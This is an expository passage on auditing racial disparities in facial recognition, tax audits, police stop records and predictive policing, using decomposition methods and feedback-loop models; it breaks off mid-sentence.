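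The calculation has weak points. The ceiling is based on residents, but the true figure depends on passers-by, and the ceiling comes from a slightly different period. The ten alerts may not be independent, since one person who resembles someone on the list could set off several. The test also covers an imbalance in only one direction, which was chosen after the results were known. Counting equally unlikely results in the other direction raises the probability from 1.2% to 1.8%.

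The Met is right that ten false alerts is a small sample. It is compatible with a long-run Black share of false alerts anywhere from 44% to 97%, so it gives little indication of how large the disparity is. The Met may also have compared the false alerts with all 2,077 alerts instead of with the faces scanned. If about half of all alerts concerned Black people, eight of the ten false alerts would be unremarkable. But that baseline would already reflect where the cameras were placed and who was on the watchlist.

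The watchlist matters because a false alert involves two people, the passer-by and someone on the list who looks like them. Suppose the software confuses only people of the same ethnic group, and is equally likely to do so in every group. A group's false alerts are then proportional to its scans multiplied by its entries on the list. If Black people make up 40% of the scans and 60% of the list, that gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Treating everyone else as one group gives 0.6 × 0.4, also 0.24. Black people would receive half the false alerts, and the correct row of the table would be 50%, although they were only 40% of those scanned.

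So a skewed watchlist could produce much of the imbalance even if the software had no faults and placement added no further skew. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told South West Londoner that the list is "disproportionately targeted towards ethnic minorities". To test that, an auditor would need the ethnic makeup of the list at each deployment. Such records have been slow to arrive. Hyphen (2024) reported that the Met could not provide an ethnic breakdown of the people its officers had approached. Garbett has since asked the force to publish its bias assessments for watchlists and locations.

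Larger numbers would also help. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, issued after the High Court rejected a challenge in 2026, gives 12 false alerts in more than three million faces for the previous year. That period probably overlaps with the earlier one, so an auditor can't simply add the 12 to the 10.

### What the accuracy tests can detect

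The Met's evidence that its software treats groups alike comes largely from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software used by the Met and South Wales Police. In summer 2022, volunteers wearing barcoded badges joined the crowds at four live deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. The researchers later replayed the video against a list of 178,000 photographs of other people, with equal numbers from each demographic group, and counted false matches across about 4,000 walk-pasts.

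| Threshold | Listed people found | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Asian volunteers made 26% of the walk-pasts, Black volunteers 29% and White volunteers 45%. At a threshold of 0.56, the excess of false matches among Black volunteers was statistically significant. After adjusting for each group's share of the walk-pasts, the software was about eleven times as likely to produce a false match for a Black volunteer as for a White one. At thresholds of 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no significant difference and judged the system equitable. According to Jacques, the Met uses a threshold of at least 0.60, and typically 0.64.

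At 0.64, however, there were no false matches to compare. Zero errors in 4,000 walk-pasts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.004% against a watchlist of 10,000. That rate would produce about 130 false alerts over the Met's 3.1 million faces, and the Met recorded ten. The test was therefore too small to show whether errors are equal across groups at the rates seen on the street. The ten real cases are few, but they provide information that the laboratory test doesn't.

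The test found that the chance of a false alert grows roughly in proportion to the number of photographs on the watchlist, so Mansfield divided the rate for 178,000 photographs by 17.8 to estimate the rate for 10,000. With adjusted settings at a threshold of 0.60, the estimate was about 1 in 6,000. A force that doubles its watchlist roughly doubles the false alerts per scan, even if it uses the same software on the same street.

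The same people also tended to trigger the errors. With those adjusted settings, seven volunteers accounted for all 12 false matches. Repeat exposure does most harm to people who resemble someone on the list. If they walk past the camera every day, they face a much higher risk than the average rate implies.

Essex Police, east of London, uses different software, from Corsight. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past working police vans in Chelmsford. The system found only about half of those on the watchlist, and it was significantly more likely to find Black participants than others. It also made six false matches, four of them of Black people, who were a quarter of the sample. If every participant were equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance that four or more of the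 six would be Black is 3.8%, using the formula above.

Even when every match is correct, a higher hit rate for Black people means that if two people are equally wanted and walk past equally often, the Black person is more likely to be stopped. The same pattern can't be assumed for other systems. In Mansfield's results for the Met's software, the hit rate was lower for Black women (83%) than for all volunteers (89%), though the gap was just short of statistical significance.

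Tests of the same system can also give different results. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) ran the Corsight software on the footage from 2022. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that it found 89% of people on the watchlist, far above the Cambridge figure of about half. Black men were again the most likely to be matched correctly, though not by a significant margin. The gap between the two tests suggests that street conditions and settings matter a great deal, so an auditor should test a system as the police run it. Essex Police had paused its deployments over the possible bias but resumed them in April 2026. Corsight says the force has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match.

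### From vans to lampposts

In October 2025 the Met began a six-month pilot in Croydon with cameras on lampposts and buildings instead of vans. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. The vans had scanned only about a quarter as many faces there in more than 30 deployments. The Met told Computer Weekly that it did not regard the cameras as permanent, and it switches them on only when officers are nearby. For counting exposures, the hours the cameras are on matter more than whether they are called permanent.

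Statewatch's *England* reports that the pilot produced one false alert and that the Met had not released the full evaluation. One false alert is a good result for accuracy, but it doesn't show how many of the 470,000 scans were of the same commuters and shoppers, week after week, in one of the boroughs that prompted the complaints about placement.

The next sites are in the West End. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reports plans for dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of 2026. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, expects them to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that scanning on Oxford Street will start in December. At 200,000 faces a day, the central London cameras would scan more faces in 18 days than the Met did in all of 2025.

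Scans on that scale would dominate any citywide figure. Croydon's share of London's scans could fall sharply while its residents were scanned as often as before, and an auditor who tracked only shares would record an improvement. Calculating scans per resident for each borough avoids this mistake.

Comparisons of exposure also need to cover every force that scans the same people. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in their own trial, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Someone who commutes by train to a job on Oxford Street could pass both forces' cameras on the same morning, and neither force's log would show that both had scanned them.

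## Separating the effect of placement from the effect of errors

Police may scan one group more often than another, using software that also makes more mistakes on that group. To judge what better software would achieve, an auditor needs to know how much of the extra harm comes from the extra scans and how much from the extra mistakes. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this kind of problem in 1955. In its classic use, it compares death rates in two populations, one of which may have a higher rate because more of its people are old. It divides the gap into a part due to the age mix and a part due to the death rates at each age.

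If every error counts as 1, harm per person is exposure multiplied by the error rate, so the method carries over directly:

exposure part = difference in exposure × average error rate

error part = difference in error rate × average exposure

The table uses the earlier example of groups A and B but raises group A's error rate from 2 to 3 false alerts per 100,000 scans. Each average is the midpoint between the two groups' values.

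| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per person per year | 12 | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| False alerts per 100,000 scans | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| False alerts per 100,000 people per year | 36 | 6 | 30 | |

The exposure part is 9 × 2.5 = 22.5 and the error part is 1 × 7.5 = 7.5, which add up to the gap of 30. On this split, three-quarters of the gap comes from how often police scan each group.

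### Why the two parts overlap

Better software could prevent more false alerts than the error part of the gap includes. If the vendor brought group A's error rate down to group B's, A's false alerts would fall from 36 to 24, a drop of 12. If police instead scanned A as rarely as B, A's false alerts would fall to 9, a drop of 27. These drops add up to 39, more than the gap of 30, because either change would remove the same 9 alerts. Those 9 happen only because group A has both more scans and a higher error rate, and Kitagawa's averages assign half of them to the placement part and half to the error part.

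An auditor can also report the overlap separately, with 18 for exposure alone, 3 for errors alone and 9 for the two combined. Exposure then accounts for 60% to 90% of the gap, depending on how much of the overlap is assigned to it. Ratios avoid this problem because they leave no overlap to assign. Group A has 4 times the scans and 1.5 times the error rate of group B, so it has 6 times the harm.

The split doesn't show what caused either part. Suppose the software makes 2 errors per 100,000 scans in good light and 4 in poor light, regardless of group. Police scan people in group B only in good light, and people in group A six times a year in good light and six times in poor light. Group A's average error rate is then 3, as in the table, and the method attributes 7.5 of the gap to errors. But the whole gap comes from where police put the cameras, because the software is equally accurate for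 both groups at any given site.

The effect of a remedy also depends on whether the remaining scans take place in good or poor light. Suppose police cut group A to three scans a year. A's harm would fall to 6, level with B's, if all three took place in good light, but only to 12 if all three took place in poor light. Multiplying three scans by A's average error rate would predict 9 in both cases. An auditor can catch this mistake by comparing error rates site by site before dividing the gap between placement and errors.

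Economists often use a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It fits a regression to each group and divides a gap, such as a wage gap, into a part explained by characteristics like schooling and an unexplained part. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that the two methods have the same aim but overlap only in special circumstances. Opacic, in *Disparity Analysis*, calls such splits descriptive and contrasts them with a prescriptive approach, which estimates how a gap would change if someone intervened. Deciding which cameras to move calls for the prescriptive approach.

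More elaborate methods can also go wrong. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a jobs programme that helps people in one city more than in another. The gap may come from differences in the participants or in the local labour markets, and common methods of dividing it between these causes can attribute it to the wrong one.

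Chance can inflate the error part as well. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the usual summary measures exaggerate differences between groups because they treat random variation in each group's results as real. A system with identical error rates for everyone will therefore tend to look unequal, especially when some groups are small. In the worked example, if each group has 100,000 residents, group B's error rate is based on six false alerts in 300,000 scans, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.7 to 4.4 per 100,000. Group A's rate of 3 is well inside that range, so the whole error part could be chance. The exposure gap is based on 1.5 million scans and is hardly in doubt.

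### Tax audits in the United States

In American tax audits, selection within a programme may account for more of the racial disparity than placement does. Placement contributes because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) concentrates audits on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, so they are exposed to more audits. For the 2014 tax year, 19% of returns claimed the credit, and those returns received just over half of the audits. The IRS audited 1.44% of claimants and 0.31% of everyone else.

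An audit burdens the taxpayer even when the return is correct. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of claimants by post, and about two-thirds begin before it has paid the refund, which it then typically freezes. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the credit.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits from a single tax year. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group. The calculation starts from the Black share of the population and adjusts it according to how common each name and neighbourhood is among Black people and among others. It assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are independent within each race, which is probably not quite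 true.

The researchers then estimated the audit gap in two ways. One method splits each return between the two groups, so a taxpayer with a 30% probability of being Black counts as 0.3 of a Black taxpayer and 0.7 of a non-Black taxpayer. This understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The other method fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black and uses its slope as the gap. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often.

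The researchers checked both conditions by matching 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The lower estimate is an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The upper estimate is 1.71% and 0.36%, a ratio of 4.7.

The finding depends heavily on that check. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that researchers who have only proxies for race can generally determine only a range of possible values for a disparity. The widest such range that Elzayn and colleagues considered for the tax data did not show which group the IRS audited more. The narrower range depends on the pattern in North Carolina holding nationally. Voter records from six other states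 gave similar results, and a separate working paper found an audit gap in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments.

### How much of the audit gap is selection

On the lower estimate, 32% of Black taxpayers and 17% of others claimed the credit. Among claimants, the IRS audited 2.99% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others. Different claim rates can't explain this gap in audit rates, because everyone compared here claimed the credit.

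Elzayn and colleagues split the overall gap into three parts. They found that selection among claimants made up 70% to 73% of it, the higher claiming rate among Black taxpayers made up 20% to 21%, and selection among people who didn't claim made up the rest. These shares depend on how much weight the split gives to the gap among claimants. The table compares their preferred split with one that uses Kitagawa's averages, calculated here from the rates they published, and with two that each use one group's claiming rate as the weight.

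| Weighting | Selection among claimants | Difference in claiming | Selection among non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elzayn and colleagues' preferred split | 70–73% | 20–21% | 7–8% |
| Kitagawa's averages | 58–60% | 31–33% | 9% |
| Black taxpayers' claiming rate | 78–83% | 10–14% | 7–8% |
| Other taxpayers' claiming rate | 32–41% | 48–57% | 10% |

Selection among claimants is the largest part of the disparity in three of the four versions, but in the last, the difference in claiming is larger. An earlier abstract of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* called selection among claimants "the main source" of the disparity. The 2024 text calls it "an important driver", which fits the table better.

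This part partly reflects a decision about what to look for, so calling it "errors" would be misleading. The IRS's main programme for choosing which claimants to audit is automated and doesn't use race. It is meant to find people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to, often for a child who didn't meet the rules. Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing claimants, each auditing the same share as the IRS did. They used nearly 72,000 randomly chosen audits, which show what an audit would find on an ordinary return.

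| How the IRS would choose | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Even if the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, it would audit Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others. By the lower estimate, 27% of their returns had mistakes about children, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure may be one reason, since people generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they live together and help support the child. The largest underpayments usually came from hidden business income, and the people who hid the most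 were disproportionately not Black. If the IRS instead looked for the largest underpayments of any kind, it would audit Black claimants at a lower rate than others.

The actual gap among claimants is 1.96 percentage points, and perfect prediction of overclaims would still leave a gap of 1.08 points. Some of the other 0.88 points probably comes from prediction errors. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's name was missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns and 37% of those on other claimants' returns, so the data are less useful for confirming that a Black father is entitled to claim.

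Changing the target to the largest underpayments would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost. They suggest cutting the cost by checking more business deductions by post, and report that the IRS has announced plans to study this. That study would not by itself change how the IRS chooses whom to audit.

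### What recorded encounters leave out

Elzayn and colleagues had data on every return, including the 99% that the IRS didn't audit. Researchers who study policing rarely have such complete data, because police records usually list the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how badly such records can mislead researchers if race affects whom officers stop.

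Suppose officers see 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people. In each group, 20 people are doing something serious and 80 are doing something minor. Officers stop everyone who is doing something serious, but only the Black people who are doing something minor. They use force in half of the serious stops and a tenth of the minor ones, regardless of race.

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
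| People officers see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops | 100 | 20 |
| Uses of force | 18 | 10 |
| Force per 100 stops | 18 | 50 |
| Force per 1,000 people seen | 18 | 10 |

Black people face 1.8 times the risk of force that white people face, but an auditor with only the stop records would find force in 50% of white stops and 18% of Black stops, and might conclude that officers are biased against white people. The 80 minor stops of Black people rarely lead to force, so they lower the rate for Black stops, and the records include no white people stopped for the same behaviour. Comparing what happens in stops after gunshot alerts would have the same problem if the alerts lead officers to stop some groups more readily than others.

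Knox and colleagues derived a correction. Let ρ be the share of stops of Black people that officers would not have made had the person been white, which is 0.8 in this example. Then:

extra force per Black stop = (Black force rate − white force rate) + ρ × white force rate

This gives (0.18 − 0.50) + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.08, so 8 of the 18 uses of force would not have happened to white people in the same circumstances.

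The researchers applied this approach to about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops suggested that officers had handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

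The correction depends on ρ, and stop records provide almost no information about its value. Knox and colleagues used plausible values from earlier research, setting ρ at 0.32 for stops of Black people. A later *Corrigendum* revisits a table of estimates that uses ρ. The method also assumes that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black person pass, and that the records include every use of force. The correction is zero if ρ is zero, but if ρ is positive, the records understate the disparity.

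### Replies to the argument

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) defends a narrower use of recorded cases. Researchers can test a prosecutor's decisions to charge arrested people for discrimination if they can see all the information that drives those decisions, even if they don't know what drove the arrests. The paper calls this condition subset ignorability and proves that it is weaker than the one earlier work relied on.

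The reply is right about the question it addresses. In the example above, a researcher who knew what each person had been doing could compare serious stops across the two groups. Officers used force in half of those stops in both groups, so the researcher would correctly find no discrimination in the use of force. But Black people would still experience 8 more uses of force per 1,000 people seen, because of the extra stops. Knox and colleagues also doubt that police records contain enough information for such comparisons, since an officer's suspicion or sense of threat can affect both the stop and the force that follows.

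Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, accept that records mislead but object to measuring the effect of race only among people whom police stopped. They show that this effect can point in the opposite direction from the effect among everyone police encounter, even if officers discriminate against the same group both in stops and in the use of force. They propose a ratio instead:

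risk ratio = ratio of force per stop × bias factor

The bias factor is the exposure ratio from the previous section, with stops as the exposures and the people officers see as the comparison population. In the example, force per stop is 0.36 times as high for Black people and stops are 5 times as common, so the true ratio is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8.

The New York stop records alone show that police used force 1.29 times as often per stop against Black people as against white people. When Zhao and colleagues included a bias factor to account for differences in who was stopped, the ratio rose to 13.6 using one population survey and as high as 32.3 using another. At the lower ratio, those differences contribute a factor of about 10.5, so most of the disparity comes from whom officers stop.

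The size of these ratios is uncertain because nobody counts the people whom officers see and ignore. Zhao and colleagues had to assume that those people resembled the general population or people who reported contact with police. Of the two surveys they used, one covered an area larger than the city and the other covered the whole country. Their main figures also don't adjust for where the encounters took place or what people were doing. When they compared stops with residents precinct by precinct, the Central Park precinct had only 25 residents on record, so nearly everyone officers saw there was a visitor.

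*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) uses anonymised mobile phone data to estimate who is in each precinct during the day, rather than who lives there. It also proposes a measure of the combined effect of race and place. Its conclusions hold under large violations of its assumptions, but location data still can't show whom an officer noticed.

Even a perfect count of encounters would leave out the decision about where to send officers. Knox and colleagues warn that their method takes this decision as given. Suppose the city in the example has equal numbers of Black and white residents, but heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods mean that officers see 3,000 Black people for every 1,000 white people. Officers would then use force on 54 Black people for every 10 white people, a ratio of 5.4. This is the product of the Black-to-white ratios for being seen (3), being stopped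 once seen (5) and facing force once stopped (0.36).

An auditor can calculate only the 0.36 from stop records. Calculating the 5 also requires a count of encounters, and calculating the 3 requires comparing encounters with the number of residents. Whether the heavier patrols are justified is a separate question, which an auditor can't answer from police crime records alone because earlier patrols helped create those records.

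## Predictive policing: when placement creates the data

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts how much crime each small area of a city will have on the next shift, and police patrol the areas with the highest forecasts. The forecasts come from past crime records, which partly reflect where officers patrolled before. Heavier patrols can therefore add to an area's crime records and raise its later forecasts, a feedback loop like the one closer monitoring created in Suresh and Guttag's factory example.

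### From hot-spot maps to daily forecasts

In hot-spot policing, the older practice, an analyst maps recent crimes, usually from the past month or year, and officers patrol where the crimes cluster. A common technique is kernel density estimation, which puts a small smooth mound on the map at the location of each crime and adds the mounds together. A burglary counts the same whether it happened yesterday or three weeks ago.

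PredPol, one of the first commercial forecasting programs, gives more weight to recent crimes. According to the news site The Markup (2021), professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted it from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. The idea is that one successful burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast for an area as:

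expected crime today = μ + the sum, over past crimes, of θωe^(−ωt)

Here μ is the area's background rate, t is the number of days since each past crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which that effect fades. If ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday adds about 18 times as much to today's forecast as one 30 days ago. Officers receive a map of boxes 500 feet on each side, about the size of a city block. The program uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and no data on race.

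### How patrols add to the record

Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrol one of them more. Officers there see and record more deals. The software then forecasts more crime in that district, so commanders send more officers, who record still more deals.

This loop depends on discovered crimes, which officers come across themselves. Reported crimes reach the police through victims and witnesses, for example in a 911 call, whether or not an officer is nearby. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research finding that victims and witnesses make about 80% of reports and police on the scene about 6%. These shares must vary a lot by type of crime, since burglary victims usually have much more reason to call the police than drug buyers do.

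### The two-neighbourhood urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds balls representing the crimes recorded in each neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the neighbourhood it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball for that neighbourhood to the urn.

The table shows one possible run, starting with one ball each. It omits days when the officer finds nothing, because those days leave the urn unchanged.

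| Discovery | Where the officer was | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of going to A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 60% |

After three discoveries, the urn holds five balls, and between one and four of them are for neighbourhood A. If the neighbourhoods have equal crime, those four outcomes are equally likely. So half the time, one neighbourhood is already due to get 80% of the patrols.

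More data doesn't fix this. When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols going to A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If each neighbourhood starts with one ball, every split is equally likely. If A starts with 60 balls and B with 40, A's share averages 60% and usually settles between 50% and 70%. The old records therefore usually give A more patrols permanently, even though the neighbourhoods are identical.

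When the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give A 47.6% of visits, but Ensign and colleagues proved that under the urn model the officer eventually goes only to B. When the urn is split evenly, 47.6% of new balls are for A, which matches its share of crime. But once A's share of the urn falls to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are for A, so its share keeps falling.

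With rates this close, A's share of patrols falls very slowly. If each starts with 50 balls, A would still get about a third of the patrols after 100,000 recorded crimes. A city might change its software many times before reaching the outcome the theorem describes.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a ball for the crime only if the second ball is for the other neighbourhood. If police spend 90% of their days in A, they drop 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B.

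Suppose that over 100 days the officer visits A 90 times and B 10 times, and finds a crime on half the visits to each. The raw record has 45 crimes for A and 5 for B. The rule keeps an average of 4.5 from each, which correctly shows that the two are equal, but it discards an average of 41 of the 50 records. A related approach keeps all the records and divides each count by the share of days spent there, giving 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 for A and 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 for B.

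To use either method, the police need to know how often officers visited each area. Neither method helps if officers never go to B.

### How much reported crime helps

Reported crimes weaken the loop because they arrive from both neighbourhoods every day. Let a and b be the true crime rates and x the long-run share of patrols going to A. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both track true crime, then:

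x = a(1 + x) ÷ [a(1 + x) + b(2 − x)]

An area's crimes enter the record once through reports, and again through discovery on days when the officer is there. Ensign and colleagues estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.36 drug crimes a day for two areas of Oakland, California, so the correct share of patrol days for the busier area is 61%. If the urn model uses only discovered crimes, that area's share moves towards 100%. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, it settles at about 66%. If discovered crimes have only 6% of the weight, it settles at about 61.3%, close to the correct share.

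In the urn model, the feedback loop is serious for drug offences but minor for burglary, provided that reports are accurate. The PredPol algorithm was less stable. Ensign and colleagues ran it 300 times on the Oakland data, simulating a year each time. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes. With the correction, the shares centred on the right values but remained noisy.

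### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit. Their 2016 article *To predict and serve?*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, compared police drug records with an independent estimate of drug use. For the estimate, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

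Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Ensign and colleagues compared two areas from these data. One had 609 recorded incidents and the other, chosen at random, had 7. That is a ratio of 87 to 1, but the estimated ratio of actual drug crime was 1.6 to 1.

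Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. To test for feedback, they increased observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and fed those crimes back into it. The gap between forecasts for targeted areas and for other areas grew over the year, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

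Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors, in private homes or at social events. This is a reasonable defence of the estimate, though it doesn't cover dealing, which is probably more concentrated. Some of the 200-fold difference may therefore be real, but dealing would have to be extremely unevenly distributed to explain all of it.

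PredPol's makers also said the program wasn't meant for drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. The Markup later found that some departments did use the program for drugs, including Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. The 20% increase is the weaker part of the study because Lum and Isaac assumed it rather than measuring it.

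### When victims don't report

Restricting the software to reported crime would largely remove the feedback loop in the urn model, but only if victims in every area were equally likely to call the police. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested what happens when they aren't. They used a 2014 survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, said whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

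If Usaquén, where 13% of victims report crimes, has 200 crimes in a month, the police hear of 26. If Kennedy, where 28% of victims report them, has 100, the police hear of 28. Kennedy then appears to have slightly more crime than Usaquén, though it has half as much.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime at the survey's rates, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol on the remaining crimes and picked the 50 grid cells with the highest forecasts each day, about 5.7% of the city. Across 189 test days and 50 runs, Usaquén received 20% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy received 126%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report crimes, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the errors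 came mainly from the data.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots close to the right level in many districts. But the adjusted forecasts often picked the wrong cells, because the police would still not know where in the district the unreported crimes had happened. The survey also asked people where they lived, not where the crime took place.

The errors did not follow wealth. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts, and the over-policed districts were middle to lower class. In Usaquén, people who want police protection are harmed by being left out. Akpinar and colleagues warn that other cities may differ, and they did not simulate the effect of patrols on the data.

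Policing can also affect whether people report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news coverage of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A forecast based on crime reports would then predict less crime where people had lost trust in the police.

### What PredPol predicted in 38 places

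While the simulations use the algorithm under controlled conditions, The Markup analysed the predictions that police forces actually received. Gizmodo, another news site, had found millions of PredPol predictions on an unsecured server. The Markup examined 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021, and matched each one to its census block group.

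In 32 of the 38 places, the 5% of block groups with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted block groups had a higher share of white residents. Low-income households made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas in 27 places. Correlations within places were modest, with a median of 0.16 between predictions and the Black population and −0.26 between predictions and the white population.

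Block groups can hide some of the pattern. The Markup also looked at individual blocks in areas whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of 46 majority-white block groups, predictions fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents than the rest of the group. The analysis can also err in the other direction. In some of the ten places that didn't fit the general trend, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks or main roads that happened to be in wealthier white areas.

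PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that areas received more patrol boxes because their residents reported more crime. That could be true, and it would explain many of the disparities without any feedback from patrols. But the Bogotá simulation shows why more reports don't establish that those areas had more crime. MacDonald also said that one department, in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts by mistake. One block group there, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in under two years, or about 19 a day.

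In 2018 a team led by one of the company's founders estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the software somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt this fix because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

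However, predictions expose residents to more policing only if officers act on them. Nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded. In Plainfield, New Jersey, records showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions, though the records may be incomplete. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. The Markup's figures are therefore good evidence of where the software predicted crime, but weak evidence of how much extra policing residents experienced.

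### The Los Angeles field trial

A field trial can measure what officers do with the forecasts. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two in Kent, England. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that the software outperformed human analysts' maps and modestly reduced crime, but that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

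Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used the Los Angeles trial to look for racial bias. Human analysts chose 20 hot spots on some days, and the algorithm chose them on others. The researchers found no significant difference in the racial proportions of arrests between the two sets of days. Arrests were higher at the locations the algorithm chose, but lower or about the same after adjustment for the amount of crime there.

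This is useful evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more racially skewed than the analysts did over the trial. It could not detect several other kinds of harm:

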